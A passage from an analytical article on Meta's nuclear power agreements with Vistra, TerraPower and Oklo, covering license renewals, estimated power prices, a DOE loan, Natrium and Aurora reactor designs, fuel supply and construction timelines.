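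Vistra still has time to apply for the extensions. Under a long-standing NRC rule, an owner that applies at least five years before a license expires can keep the reactor running until the agency decides. That gives Vistra until about 2031 for Beaver Valley 1 and about 2032 for Davis-Besse. The NRC has been approving extensions steadily, and it took less than a year to renew the licenses at Robinson and Hatch.

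Renewal is still more than a formality, because the owner has to show that it can manage decades of wear. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid, which the plant uses in its cooling water to help control the reaction, had eaten a cavity almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant stayed shut for two years, and its owner replaced the lid. The episode shows that an old plant can develop unexpected, expensive problems, though it will not prevent a renewal 30 years later. The public documents do not specify what happens to Meta's contract, or who compensates whom, if Davis-Besse closes in 2037.

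### What Meta may be paying

Neither company has published the price, but Vistra told investors how much it expected the contracts to add to its cash flow, which allows a rough estimate.

Once every uprate is running, Vistra expects the existing output it sells to Meta to raise its yearly cash flow by about 8% to 10%, and the uprates to add another 5% to 7%. These percentages are relative to its 2026 cash flow guidance of $3.925 billion to $4.725 billion (Vistra, 2026). At the midpoint of $4.325 billion, the existing output would add $346 million to $433 million a year and the uprates $216 million to $303 million, not counting the cost of building the uprates.

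The uprates are the better guide to the price, because all of their income is new. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Vistra expects about 80% of the contracts' additional earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization to become cash flow. Dividing $216 million and $303 million by 0.8 gives earnings of about $270 million to $378 million a year.
2. At the national capacity factor, 433 MW produces about 3.46 million MWh a year.
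3. Dividing the earnings by the output gives about $78 to $110 per MWh.

A plant needs few additional staff after an uprate, so its extra earnings should be fairly close to what the customer pays. **By this estimate, Meta will pay roughly $78 to $110 per MWh for energy and capacity from the uprates.** Using the ends of Vistra's guidance instead of the midpoint widens the range to about $71 to $120. These figures are for the mid-2030s, when all the uprates should be running. If the contract price rises each year, it would be lower at the start.

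For comparison, Jefferies estimated the Clinton deal at around $70 per MWh, and possibly as much as $88. A higher price for Vistra's uprates would make sense, since they require spending on new equipment.

The same method gives only the price increase for the existing output, about $25 to $31 per MWh over what Vistra's 2026 guidance assumes. It does not give the full price, because Vistra has not published what it already earns from those plants. Jefferies put the premium for Clinton at about $20, but compared that contract with market prices expected from 2028. Some of Vistra's increase might have come anyway, as older and cheaper sales expired.

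If Meta paid the estimated uprate price for everything, it would owe between $1.6 billion and $2.3 billion a year by 2034. This is a high guess because the existing output may well be cheaper, and much of the expense would be offset by energy and capacity that Meta would otherwise have to buy. Even that amount is small compared with the $31.1 billion Meta spent on servers, data centers and networks in a single quarter of 2026.

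### The Energy Department's $4.2 billion loan

On 5 October 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally committed to lend Vistra up to $4.2 billion, which would finance much of the uprate and modernization work at Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley (*Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power*, 2026). The loan would come from the department's Office of Energy Dominance Financing, formerly its Loan Programs Office. The commitment also includes an option to finance possible uprates at Comanche Peak, which are unrelated to Meta.

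The department had not lent Vistra anything at that point, although its headline used the word "investment". Vistra must first meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions, which the department did not list, and then both sides must sign final loan documents. *DOE intends to loan Vistra $4.2B for nuclear fleet improvements* (DiGangi, 2026) is more accurate in saying that the department "intends to loan" the money.

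It is tempting to divide $4.2 billion by the 433 MW of new capacity, which gives $9.7 million per megawatt, and to call that the cost of the uprates. There are several reasons not to:

- **The loan pays for more than the uprates.** It also covers modernization that would help all 4,048 MW of existing capacity run for another 20 years. A new pump or control system might be necessary for that even if the plant's output never rose.
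- **A loan is not a cost.** The department's loans of this kind can normally cover at most 80% of a project. If Vistra borrowed the full $4.2 billion on those terms, the whole program would cost at least $5.25 billion.
- **The amount is a maximum.** Vistra may borrow less, and the announcement does not make clear whether the option for Comanche Peak would come out of the same $4.2 billion.

The first point makes the result of the division too high as an estimate of what the uprates cost, while the second could make it too low. Vistra mixes the categories similarly in its own accounts. The spending plan behind its January forecasts included some life-extension work that it had expected to do anyway before seeking longer licenses.

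Those forecasts suggest that the uprates account for only part of the $4.2 billion. On the estimate above, the uprates would earn about $325 million a year. If they cost the full $4.2 billion, 20 years of that income would give a return of only about 4.5% a year, before tax. Vistra told investors to expect a return in the mid-teens on its own money, after borrowing. Income after the contracts end would improve the 4.5% figure, and Vistra's costs may have risen since January. But it is more likely that a good part of the $4.2 billion is for keeping the plants open.

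The loan would also put some of the risk on taxpayers, although in January Josh Kail, a Pennsylvania state representative, had praised the deal as a "private investment that benefits communities without shifting the burden to taxpayers". Vistra would have to repay the Energy Department with interest, but if it could not, the government would carry part of the loss. Meta's promise to buy the power for 20 years makes a default less likely, and it probably helped Vistra get the offer.

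## What has Meta agreed with TerraPower?

Meta is paying for early development of two Natrium reactors, a design from TerraPower, the Bellevue, Washington, company that Bill Gates and others founded. The two reactors could deliver 690 MW from as early as 2032. Meta also holds rights to the energy from up to six more, which would add about 2.1 GW by 2035 if built. TerraPower has not yet finished its first reactor, whereas Vistra is selling Meta power from reactors that have run for decades. The public terms do not oblige TerraPower to build any of the eight reactors.

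### Funding for two units, rights to six

In January, TerraPower (2026) announced the deal as an agreement for eight plants. According to the announcement, the agreement "supports the early development activities" for two units and gives Meta rights to energy from up to six others.

| | First two units | Up to six more |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta has agreed | Funding for early development | Energy rights |
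| Steady output | 690 MW | 2,070 MW |
| Target date | As early as 2032 | 2035 |
| Site announced by early December 2026 | None | None |

Energy rights entitle Meta to the output of the further units if they are built. They work much like an option. If electricity is scarce in 2035, the rights will be worth a lot. If it is plentiful, Meta may be able to decline the power, depending on terms that neither company has published.

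The deal for the first two units is firmer, but still much less firm than the Vistra contracts. Neither Meta nor TerraPower has announced a power purchase agreement for them. Press reports have sometimes claimed more than the companies did. Shenk (2026), in *US cost-sharing thrusts next-gen nuclear into construction phase*, counted the Meta deal, "for eight Natrium units", among the contracts that reactor developers had signed to sell their output. Nuclear News' *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026) described the TerraPower terms as less developed than Oklo's, which fits the published wording better.

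The companies have not disclosed how much Meta is paying or the conditions for going on to construction. Site studies and a permit application cost a small fraction of what a reactor does, so the payment could be modest by Meta's standards. The conditions might, for example, let Meta wait until TerraPower's first plant runs, or get its money back if the project stops.

The price of the power is also unknown. TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, said in WyoFile's *TerraPower breaks ground on a rarity* (2026) that Natrium electricity would compete on cost with combined-cycle gas plants. *Gates-backed TerraPower targets British nuclear power plant start by 2034* (Twidale, 2026) reports that the company expects a cost below £100 per MWh in Britain, where it hopes to have a reactor running by 2034. At $1.30 to the pound, that limit would be $130, well above the $78 to $110 estimated earlier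 for Vistra's uprates. But it is an upper limit for another country, so it tells us little about Meta's price.

### How a Natrium plant stores heat

TerraPower developed Natrium with GE Hitachi. The plant has a sodium-cooled fast reactor and a set of molten-salt tanks, and the tanks let it sell more electricity at some hours than at others while the reactor runs at constant power. The heat moves through the plant as follows:

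1. The reactor makes 840 MW of heat, which liquid sodium carries out of the core.
2. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop of sodium. The two loops do not mix, so the radioactive sodium stays near the reactor.
3. The second loop heats molten salt, which flows into an insulated tank.
4. Pumps send hot salt from the tank to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. The cooled salt goes to another tank and then back to be heated again.

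The plant delivers 345 MW of electricity, about 41% of the reactor's heat, when hot salt leaves the tank as fast as it arrives. If operators draw the salt out faster, the turbine can deliver 500 MW. It can sustain that output for more than five and a half hours, according to Power Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026). The extra 155 MW over five and a half hours is about 850 MWh.

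The plant has to make that energy beforehand. Suppose it runs at 500 MW for five and a half hours every evening. The reactor's heat is enough for:

345 MW × 24 hours = 8,280 MWh a day

Running at 500 MW for the 5.5-hour evening peak uses 2,750 MWh, which leaves 5,530 MWh for the other 18.5 hours. The plant can therefore average only about 299 MW for the rest of the day, and slightly less in practice because some heat escapes.

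The same applies to eight units:

- **Steady output:** 8 × 345 MW = 2,760 MW, which the companies round to 2.8 GW (the figure that goes into Meta's 6.6 GW total).
- **Peak output:** 8 × 500 MW = 4,000 MW.
- **Difference:** 1,240 MW, which is available for some hours and has to be paid back in others.

At the national capacity factor, 2,760 MW would produce about 22 TWh a year. The same calculation with the 4 GW peak would give almost 32 TWh, about 45% too much. Power Magazine described the eight units as 2.8 GW of capacity paired with 1.2 GW of storage, which is a good description as long as the storage isn't counted as additional generation.

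The storage may be more useful to the grid than to Meta, because data centers need steady power, while a grid with many solar panels has the least power to spare just after sunset. If Meta bought the whole output, it could sell the evening surplus at high prices and buy power back when it was cheap. The companies have not said who would control the extra output.

Storage also lets TerraPower begin construction earlier. The salt tanks and turbine are separate from the reactor, so in May 2025 the NRC let the company start building that part of its first plant while the agency was still reviewing the reactor.

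### The first plant, in Kemmerer

Meta's units depend on a separate project, the first Natrium plant, which TerraPower is building beside a retiring coal plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The Energy Department chose the project for its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program in 2020. When TerraPower picked the site in November 2021, it was aiming to open the plant in 2028. It has since moved the date to 2030, mainly because it could not be sure of getting fuel.

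Licensing has gone faster than planned. TerraPower applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC's staff finished their review in about 18 months instead of the expected 27. The commissioners authorized the permit on 4 March 2026, which NRC (2026) called its first construction approval for a commercial reactor in ten years. TerraPower announced the official start of construction on 23 April, almost two years after it broke ground on the non-nuclear part of the plant.

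To run the reactor, TerraPower needs an operating license as well as a construction permit. *Licensing of the Natrium® Reactor and Construction Update* (Wilson, 2026) gave March 2028 as the target for applying. If the NRC took 18 months to review the application, TerraPower would have its license in about September 2029. A 27-month review would end in June 2030, leaving little time before the planned opening.

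Sources differ on when the reactor will open. TerraPower's announcements give 2030 as the completion date, but its subsidiary has told the NRC that it expects to finish construction by February 2031. In 2025 TerraPower told Power Magazine that it planned to load fuel in 2030 and start commercial operation in 2031. So 2030 is probably when the reactor will be ready for fuel, and 2031 when customers will get power. WyoFile reported that construction would take 42 months. Counting back from February 2031, it would start in August 2027, so the 42 months probably don't include the groundwork now under way.

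TerraPower's main contractor, Bechtel, left the Natrium project in September 2026, before taking on the full construction contract. Bechtel had finished Vogtle 3 and 4 and had worked on Natrium since 2020. *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026) reported that the companies had failed to agree on terms for the next phase. Bechtel is staying to complete a facility for testing sodium equipment. TerraPower told World Nuclear News that it would invite new bids and that subcontractors already on site would keep to the schedule (*Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). The company still expected the plant to enter service in 2031, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026).

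That may be right, since most of the heavy construction is still ahead. But a new contractor has to learn an unfamiliar design and agree on who pays for overruns, which is often the hardest part to negotiate. By mid-October TerraPower had not named a replacement, and Kemmerer did not know who would house the roughly 1,600 workers it expects at the peak of construction. Bechtel was considering about seven proposals for temporary housing when it left.

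### What the first plant costs

In 2021 Levesque estimated that Kemmerer would cost about $4 billion, with the federal government paying up to half. In April 2026 he told WyoFile that labor and steel costs had "changed a lot" and that the total had risen, but he would not give a new figure.

Even the old estimate comes to $11.6 million per megawatt of steady output. Vogtle 3 and 4, which together have about 2,200 MW of capacity, cost more than double their original $14 billion, or over $12 million per megawatt. Natrium was supposed to be much cheaper than Vogtle, partly because a low-pressure reactor needs less steel and concrete.

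The comparison is a little unfair to Natrium because Kemmerer's budget also covers the sodium test facility, the reactor's design and licensing, and the development of a fuel and a factory to make it, according to Engineering News' *Natrium plant Kemmerer Unit 1* (2026). Meta's units would not incur most of these costs again. TerraPower has not published how much of the $4 billion goes to one-time costs, so outsiders can't work out what a second plant should cost.

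The first plant also had no firm buyer for its power when construction began. PacifiCorp, the utility that has backed the project since 2021, had not yet announced a power purchase agreement, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*.

### Where the fuel will come from

Natrium needs HALEU, a more highly enriched uranium that few companies make, and Levesque has said the plant will need it throughout its life. When TerraPower designed the reactor, TENEX, a Russian state company, was the only commercial supplier of HALEU in the metal form the reactor uses. Nuclear News reported in December 2022 that TerraPower was delaying the plant for lack of fuel.

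The company has since been assembling a supply chain from several partners, who would each do a different job:

- **Enrichment:** Centrus Energy makes HALEU in Piketon, Ohio, and had produced about 900 kg by mid-2025. ASP Isotopes plans an enrichment plant at Pelindaba, South Africa. Under terms agreed in October 2024, TerraPower would lend it money and buy all the plant's HALEU for ten years from 2028, including fuel for Kemmerer's first core. The Energy Department also allocated TerraPower some HALEU in 2025.
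- **Conversion to metal:** Framatome made its first metal pieces on a pilot line in Richland, Washington, by November 2025. The pilot uses natural or depleted uranium, so it has tested the process without HALEU.
- **Fabrication:** Global Nuclear Fuel–Americas is to make the finished uranium-zirconium fuel in Wilmington, North Carolina. It needs the regulator's permission to handle the higher enrichment, and in 2026 NRC still listed that request among applications it expected.

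Splitting a gram of uranium releases about one megawatt-day of heat, so a reactor producing 840 MW of heat for 91% of the year splits about 280 kg a year. Fuel in a fast reactor of this kind usually comes out after 10% to 15% of its atoms have split. By this rough calculation, one Natrium would use about 2 to 3 tonnes of fuel a year, and eight would use about 15 to 22 tonnes. Everything Centrus had made by mid-2025 would last one plant less than six months. The first core would also have to hold several years' worth of fuel at once.

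Kemmerer's first fuel load looks achievable if the South African plant opens on time or the Energy Department helps again. Fueling Meta's eight reactors would require an industry that doesn't exist yet, although firm orders for all eight would give companies a good reason to build it.

### No site for Meta's first pair

In January the companies said they aimed to identify a site for the first two units "in the coming months". Eleven months later they do not appear to have named one. Two TerraPower announcements in August mentioned the Meta agreement without giving a location, and TerraPower's only entry on the NRC's 2026 list of expected applications was the Kemmerer operating license. The list leaves out confidential information, so the companies may have chosen a site without announcing it.

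Andrew Richards, TerraPower's vice president of government affairs, said the company was looking for sites "all over the country" and that Wyoming was on the list (Madison 2026, *TerraPower-Meta Deal Could Bring Advanced Nuclear Plant To Cheyenne*). Meta is building a large data center in Cheyenne, which Richards thought would count in the city's favor. The mayor, Patrick Collins, welcomed the idea but said it had not come up.

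TerraPower also signed agreements in 2025 to explore sites in two other states. In Utah it is working with the state energy office and a land developer (Power Magazine, *TerraPower Eyes Utah for Second Commercial Natrium Reactor*). In Kansas its partner is the utility Evergy, and a state official told Axios that any location would probably be announced in 2026 (*Kansas could get next-gen nuclear power*, 2025). Both agreements predate the Meta deal, and TerraPower has not said that either site would serve Meta.

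Without a site, TerraPower can't study the ground, water supply and grid connection, which it must do before applying for a permit. If it named a site in January 2027, took a year to prepare the application, got a permit in 18 months and built the reactors in 42 months, the first pair would be ready around the end of 2032. If preparing the application took 28 months, as it did at Kemmerer, the date would slip to May 2034. TerraPower should be quicker the second time because it can reuse most of the safety case. But Meta's first site would have two reactors, and TerraPower still planned to submit a report on its dual-unit design for the NRC to review.

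### Could TerraPower build eight by 2035?

The first reason for doubt is the industry's record. Vogtle 3 and 4 opened seven years late. In Idaho, the estimated cost of a plant with six small reactors from another developer, NuScale, rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and prospective buyers dropped out, according to WyoFile's *Wyoming nuclear plant on track despite industry setback, developer says*. Federal regulators had already approved a version of NuScale's design, but that did not protect the project from rising costs.

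Natrium also needs materials and skills that the builders of water-cooled reactors lack. Madeline Cohn of the EFI Foundation, an energy research group, told Shenk that such designs require new qualifications and different construction methods. Sodium-cooled reactors have a mixed history. Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium leak and fire in 1995 and hardly ran again. Russia's BN-600 has supplied the grid since 1980, which shows that a sodium-cooled plant can work, but not that one can be built cheaply or quickly.

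TerraPower responds that it has already done the time-consuming work. In January Levesque said the company had completed its design, established its supply chain and cleared important regulatory steps. About 1,000 engineers had worked on the design for more than three years, and TerraPower says it has secured all the equipment for Kemmerer that takes longest to make.

The permit is the strongest part of that reply, because the NRC has examined the design in detail and approved it for construction. Calling the design "completed" is more generous, because several of the 12 supplier contracts that TerraPower (2026) awarded in August were for design work, including the drives that move the control rods. The supply chain is also at an early stage. In December 2024, TerraPower chose Doosan Enerbility to make major reactor parts, but World Nuclear News' *Doosan Enerbility contracted for Natrium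 components* (2026) reported a signed contract for key equipment only in August 2026.

Paying for the later units is another difficulty. The federal grant covers only Kemmerer, so TerraPower needs lenders for the rest, and lenders dislike open-ended construction costs. A critic of Utah's nuclear plans told Michigan Public (2026) she was worried that taxpayers and electricity customers would end up paying for "the next one and the next one."

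In August TerraPower (2026) chose the South Korean company Hyundai Engineering & Construction to build up to eight future Natrium reactors, with guarantees on completion, price and performance. Banks would face much less risk if Hyundai had to pay for delays and overruns, though a builder will charge for taking on that risk. The deal is still a framework agreement, and TerraPower has not published the size of the guarantees or said whether the eight reactors are Meta's.

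The schedule is harder to fix. With a 42-month build, construction of the first pair would have to start by mid-2029 for them to open by the end of 2032, well before Kemmerer begins operating. The other six would have to start by mid-2032, when TerraPower might have a year of operating experience. Richards says the lessons from building Kemmerer will carry over to all eight, and many should. But if a pump or heat exchanger wears badly in its first years of service, TerraPower could already have ordered the same part for six more plants by the time it finds out.

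**Eight units by 2035 therefore looks very unlikely.** A first pair by the mid-2030s is plausible if TerraPower settles on a site soon and Kemmerer stays close to its schedule. Levesque is aiming for 10 to 12 units a year by the end of the 2030s, though the United States has brought only three new reactors online since 2000.

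## What has Meta agreed with Oklo?

Unlike TerraPower, Oklo already owns the land where it plans to build reactors for Meta. It hopes to install up to 1.2 GW of small sodium-cooled reactors in Pike County, southern Ohio. Meta is paying in advance for some of the power, and Oklo is spending the money on fuel and early development. But Oklo, founded in 2013, has not yet completed a power reactor, and the agreement apparently does not commit it to building any for Meta.

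### Sixteen reactors in Pike County

Oklo bought the roughly 206-acre site in December 2025. The land once belonged to the Energy Department, which enriched uranium nearby for decades. In the January announcement, Oklo said the first phase could start as early as 2030 and the campus could reach 1.2 GW by 2034. In March 2026, Oklo told investors that the first phase would be 150 MW.

Each reactor, which Oklo calls an Aurora powerhouse, would produce 75 MW, according to a company fact sheet (Oklo, 2026). The full campus would therefore have 16 reactors. Nuclear News calculated the same number in January from the size of Oklo's first plant in Idaho.

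| | First phase | Full campus |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 150 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Reactors | 2 | 16 |
| Target date | Around 2030 | 2034 |
| Yearly output at the national capacity factor | 1.2 TWh | 9.6 TWh |

If the first two reactors start in 2030, Oklo will have four years to add the other 14, or one about every three and a half months.

Sixteen small reactors can refuel in turn, so the campus would usually lose only 75 MW at a time, whereas Clinton loses all its output whenever its single reactor stops. Small reactors are usually expensive to staff because each needs its own operators and maintenance. Oklo's *Aurora powerhouse project in Pike County, Ohio*, a brochure for residents, lists about 35 expected permanent jobs per reactor and another 40 to 50 for every eight reactors. That comes to 640 to 660 people for the whole campus, only 10% to 13% more per megawatt than Clinton employs.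 This would be impressively low for such small units, but Oklo has no operating plant to test the estimate against.

### What the prepayment commits each side to

Meta and Oklo signed a prepayment agreement on 5 January 2026, four days before they announced it. Oklo's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed in March, describes the agreement as a way for Meta to prepay for power and fund Oklo's development work. Oklo is to use the money to secure nuclear fuel for the first phase.

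The arrangement works somewhat like a loan that Oklo repays in electricity. If Meta paid $100 million in 2026 and Oklo took the same amount off Meta's bills in 2030, getting the project started would cost Meta about $36 million in lost interest, at 8% a year.

*Oklo Inc Earnings*, a summary of Oklo's November 2026 earnings call by the financial research company AlphaSense, reports that the agreement with Meta has binding elements, including the prepayment and reserved capacity, but is not a binding commitment to build. "Reserved capacity" presumably means that Oklo must keep a share of the campus's future output for Meta.

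That is one company's summary, but Oklo's own statements are consistent with it. Its annual report lists Meta among its "prospective customers", and Oklo said one of its tasks for the year was to turn preliminary agreements into power purchase agreements. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked in March about converting customers to binding agreements, Oklo's finance chief, Craig Bealmear, called Meta "an important anchor point" but did not mention a signed contract to buy power.

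Neither Meta nor Oklo has announced a price for the Ohio power or an obligation on Meta to buy it. Oklo's brochure calls the deal a "multi-billion-dollar clean energy agreement", and it could become one. Oklo told investors in 2024 that some hyperscalers' deals with existing nuclear plants were expected to reach $100 per MWh or more. At that price, all 16 reactors together would earn nearly $1 billion a year.

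The annual report's description of the agreement also leaves out the amount of the prepayment, the milestones for paying it, and what happens to the money if the project stops. The last omission matters most to Meta, which could lose everything it paid unless Oklo has to return the money, and even then the main risk would be that Oklo runs out of cash. Spending the money on fuel reduces Meta's risk somewhat, because Oklo could sell the uranium or use it in another reactor, whereas the site studies that TerraPower pays for have no such resale value.

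Equinix, a data center company and earlier Oklo customer, prepaid $25 million in connection with plans for 500 MW, or $50,000 per megawatt. At that rate, Meta would prepay $60 million for 1.2 GW, though this is only a rough estimate.

Fuel for even the first phase would probably cost more than that. The Energy Department has awarded Oklo five tonnes of HALEU for its first reactor in Idaho. HALEU has no standard market price, but at $20,000 per kilogram, a rough guess based on the uranium and enrichment it takes, five tonnes would cost $100 million. Two reactors in Ohio would then need $200 million of fuel before they opened. Either Meta is paying far more per megawatt than Equinix did, or its money covers only part of the fuel. Oklo could pay for the rest, since it held $3.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

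### The Aurora design and its changing size

Oklo based Aurora on Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), which the US government ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. EBR-II used sodium coolant, fast neutrons and metal fuel, as Aurora will. In a 1986 test, its operators cut the flow of coolant at full power and kept the automatic shutdown system from stopping the reactor. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died away without damaging the fuel.

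When an analyst asked why Meta had picked two developers of sodium-cooled reactors, DeWitte said that people underestimate how mature the technology is. He said the United States had built several such reactors and learned what worked. One of them, EBR-II, is good evidence that the physics and the fuel work. It is weaker evidence about cost, because it was a government research plant that produced about 20 MW of electricity, roughly a quarter of what Oklo plans for each Aurora.

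Oklo's reactor design has also grown much larger. The company began talking to the NRC in 2016 about a 1.5 MW Aurora. In 2023 it agreed to put two 15 MW units in Pike County, and it now plans 75 MW units there. Its annual report mentions possible future versions of 100 MW or more. The increases make commercial sense because a bigger reactor spreads the cost of a site and its staff over more power. But going from 1.5 MW to 75 MW means that most of the detailed engineering is new.

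Oklo's first 75 MW Aurora plant will have an ordinary steam turbine, which Siemens Energy was already making in Germany in June, as Patel (2026) reported in *In a First for Advanced Nuclear*. Buying a standard industrial turbine should save Oklo money and leave it one less new machine to debug. World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026) instead describes heat pipes that carry heat to a turbine driven by carbon dioxide, which appears to be the old 1.5 MW design.

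### Fuel for up to five reactors

On 12 November 2026 Oklo (2026) announced several contracts to buy HALEU from Centrus Energy, whose enrichment plant is also in Pike County. The contracts replace a letter of intent from June. Centrus is to start deliveries in 2029 and supply enough for up to five Auroras for "multiple years".

Five Auroras have a capacity of 375 MW, or 31% of the planned 1,200 MW. Ohio will probably get less than that, because Oklo's announcement divides the fuel among the first phase in Ohio, future Auroras elsewhere and later refueling in Idaho, although World Nuclear News reported that it was for five reactors at the Ohio campus. If the first phase is still two reactors, the contracts clearly cover 150 MW, or one-eighth, of Meta's campus.

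Meta prepays Oklo for power, Oklo prepays Centrus for fuel, and Centrus uses that money to help build new centrifuges. This is probably the most useful effect of Meta's money so far, because fuel companies have been reluctant to expand without firm orders. Centrus says it has $5.4 billion in contracts and commitments for output from the expansion, including ordinary reactor fuel for other customers.

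Centrus still has to build most of that capacity. When it signed with Oklo, it had recently shipped its first new centrifuge. If each of the five reactors needs as much fuel to start as the one in Idaho, their first loads will total 25 tonnes, about 28 times what Centrus had produced by mid-2025.

Enriched uranium must also be made into reactor fuel. It leaves the centrifuges as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which must be converted to metal and made into fuel assemblies. In March, Oklo and Centrus were still working out a joint venture for the chemical conversion. Oklo is installing equipment at a fuel factory in Idaho and aims to finish its first full assembly there in 2027, but that factory will supply the Idaho reactor. Oklo's commercial-scale factory is still only planned. Because uranium deliveries start in 2029, Oklo would have at most two years to convert the uranium, make the fuel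 and load it for the first reactor to start in 2030.

As a fallback, Oklo is looking at plutonium from the government's surplus stocks. It completed a plutonium fuel experiment with Los Alamos National Laboratory in December 2025. It would need federal permission to use the material in a power reactor, and plutonium brings much stricter security requirements.

### The first Aurora, in Idaho

Oklo is building its first Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory, and the Ohio plants depend on how that project goes. Oklo broke ground in September 2025. That month, Bloomberg's *Oklo Targets Mid-2026 Start for US Nuclear Reactor, CEO Says* (2025) reported that DeWitte expected at least one of Oklo's three reactors in a federal pilot program to start by mid-2026 and the others to be running by 2027. By March 2026 Oklo's target for the Idaho Aurora, one of the three, was 2028, which its annual report called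 "ambitious". By November the target was 2028 to 2029.

The Energy Department, rather than the NRC, is overseeing safety at the Idaho plant under the pilot program. Oklo has to get through five steps:

| Step | What it involves | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety design agreement | The two sides settle the safety requirements and approach | Approved early in 2026 |
| Preliminary safety analysis | Oklo analyzes possible accidents and the planned protections | Approved in June 2026 |
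| Final safety analysis | Oklo shows that the finished design is safe | Not expected before 2028 |
| Readiness review | The department checks the plant, procedures and staff | Not started |
| Startup approval | Oklo may start the reactor | Not started |

World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) called the June approval a major step. The approval lets Oklo continue with final design and construction, which is much of the appeal of the DOE route. TerraPower, by contrast, could build only the non-nuclear part of its plant before the NRC approved the rest.

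By August the contractor, Kiewit, had nearly finished digging the hole for the reactor, and by November Oklo reported work on structural steel and reinforcement. The largest reactor components are not yet in place.

An early 2028 startup is unlikely because Oklo does not expect to move the final safety analysis forward until 2028. The department must then approve the analysis and review the plant's readiness. After that, Oklo must load the fuel and test the reactor at increasing power. Late 2028 is possible if nothing goes wrong, but 2029 is the safer guess for a first plant of this kind.

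### What the test reactor in Texas proved

Oklo now has one working reactor. Groves, near Lockhart, Texas, reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in early August 2026, about a month after the company's 4 July target. Patel (2026), in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, reported that it was the first reactor in the pilot program to reach criticality on private land.

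Oklo took a little over 11 months to get from an empty field to a running reactor, and spent about $75 million, including $10 million for fuel. Groves is a small reactor for testing the production of isotopes, radioactive materials that hospitals and industry use. It has little in common with Aurora:

| | Groves | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing isotope production | Generating electricity |
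| Coolant | A pool of water at normal pressure | Liquid sodium |
| Neutrons | Slow | Fast |
| Fuel | Ordinary low-enriched fuel for water-cooled reactors | HALEU metal |
| Electric capacity | None | 75 MW |

Groves therefore provides no evidence about sodium pumps, steam generators or Aurora's fuel. It also does not show that Oklo can keep a power plant running for years at high temperature.

In Oklo's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), DeWitte concedes most of this. He told investors that an Aurora "is different from an isotope reactor" and that Groves had not removed the risks of later projects. He claimed that Oklo had learned how to run a nuclear project, including hiring and training operators, managing suppliers and passing a federal safety review. That is fair, since before Groves a critic could reasonably have said that Oklo had never finished a reactor of any kind. World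 Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) reported the department's approval on 24 July, so Oklo took only about two weeks to load the fuel and start the reactor.

### Licensing the Ohio plants

The Ohio plants will need licenses from the NRC, which has turned Oklo down once. In March 2020, Oklo became the first advanced reactor developer to submit a custom application for a combined license, which covers construction and operation. The NRC denied the application in January 2022, saying Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents or which equipment was essential for safety.

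The denial was "without prejudice", meaning that Oklo could apply again. The NRC had lacked the information to decide whether the reactor was safe. That was still a bad result for a company whose product was then a small and supposedly simple reactor. Oklo has since asked the agency to review parts of its work before it files a full application. In July 2025 the NRC assessed Oklo's material on siting and the environment and found no significant gaps. In 2026 it approved Oklo's principal design criteria, the basic safety requirements that the design must meet.

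In March 2026 Oklo was still preparing the new application for Ohio. DeWitte expected to seek a combined license again, but he was waiting for the NRC to rewrite its rules, which might offer a faster route. Oklo does not appear to have applied by early December.

This makes it difficult to open the first Ohio reactor in 2030. If Oklo applied in January 2027 and the NRC took 18 months, as it did for TerraPower's construction permit, Oklo would have its license in July 2028. The Idaho plant will take between 27 and 51 months from groundbreaking if it starts operating in 2028 or 2029. If construction in Ohio began when the license arrived and went at the same pace, the first reactor would open between October 2030 and October 2032. Oklo could save some time by preparing the site before it has the license, and crews may work faster the second time. But a combined license covers more than TerraPower's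 permit did, so the review could take longer.

Oklo has not announced a later date for Ohio, but **the first phase looks more likely to open in 2031 or 2032 than in 2030**. Oklo would then have only two or three years to add the other 14 reactors and reach the target of 1.2 GW by 2034, so I would not plan a data center around that date.

### Connecting to the grid

The campus also needs PJM's permission to connect. In November Oklo reported that PJM was considering 900 MW of the campus's capacity in the 2026 cluster study. In a cluster study, PJM examines a batch of proposed plants together, works out which lines and substations need upgrading, and divides the cost among the developers. The 900 MW would cover 12 of the 16 reactors, so Oklo will presumably need another application for the remaining 300 MW.

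Being in the study does not give Oklo the right to connect. Developers often withdraw when they see their share of the cost, and PJM then has to recalculate everyone else's. But 900 MW is six times the size of the first phase, so Oklo is at least planning its grid connection well ahead of its reactors.

Work in Ohio is otherwise at an early stage. Oklo planned to start studying and preparing the site in 2026. By August it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Kiewit, its contractor in Idaho, to plan the engineering and construction of the first phase.

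### Who would pay for 16 reactors?

Oklo intends to own and run its reactors and sell the electricity, whereas most reactor companies sell designs to utilities. It therefore has to find the money to build each one.

Bloomberg (2026) reported an estimate from its research arm, BloombergNEF, that Oklo's 1.2 GW and TerraPower's first 690 MW would together need more than $14 billion. That is about $7.4 million per megawatt, or roughly $9 billion for Oklo's share if both companies' reactors cost the same. At Vogtle's cost of over $12 million per megawatt, Oklo's Ohio campus alone would cost more than $14 billion.

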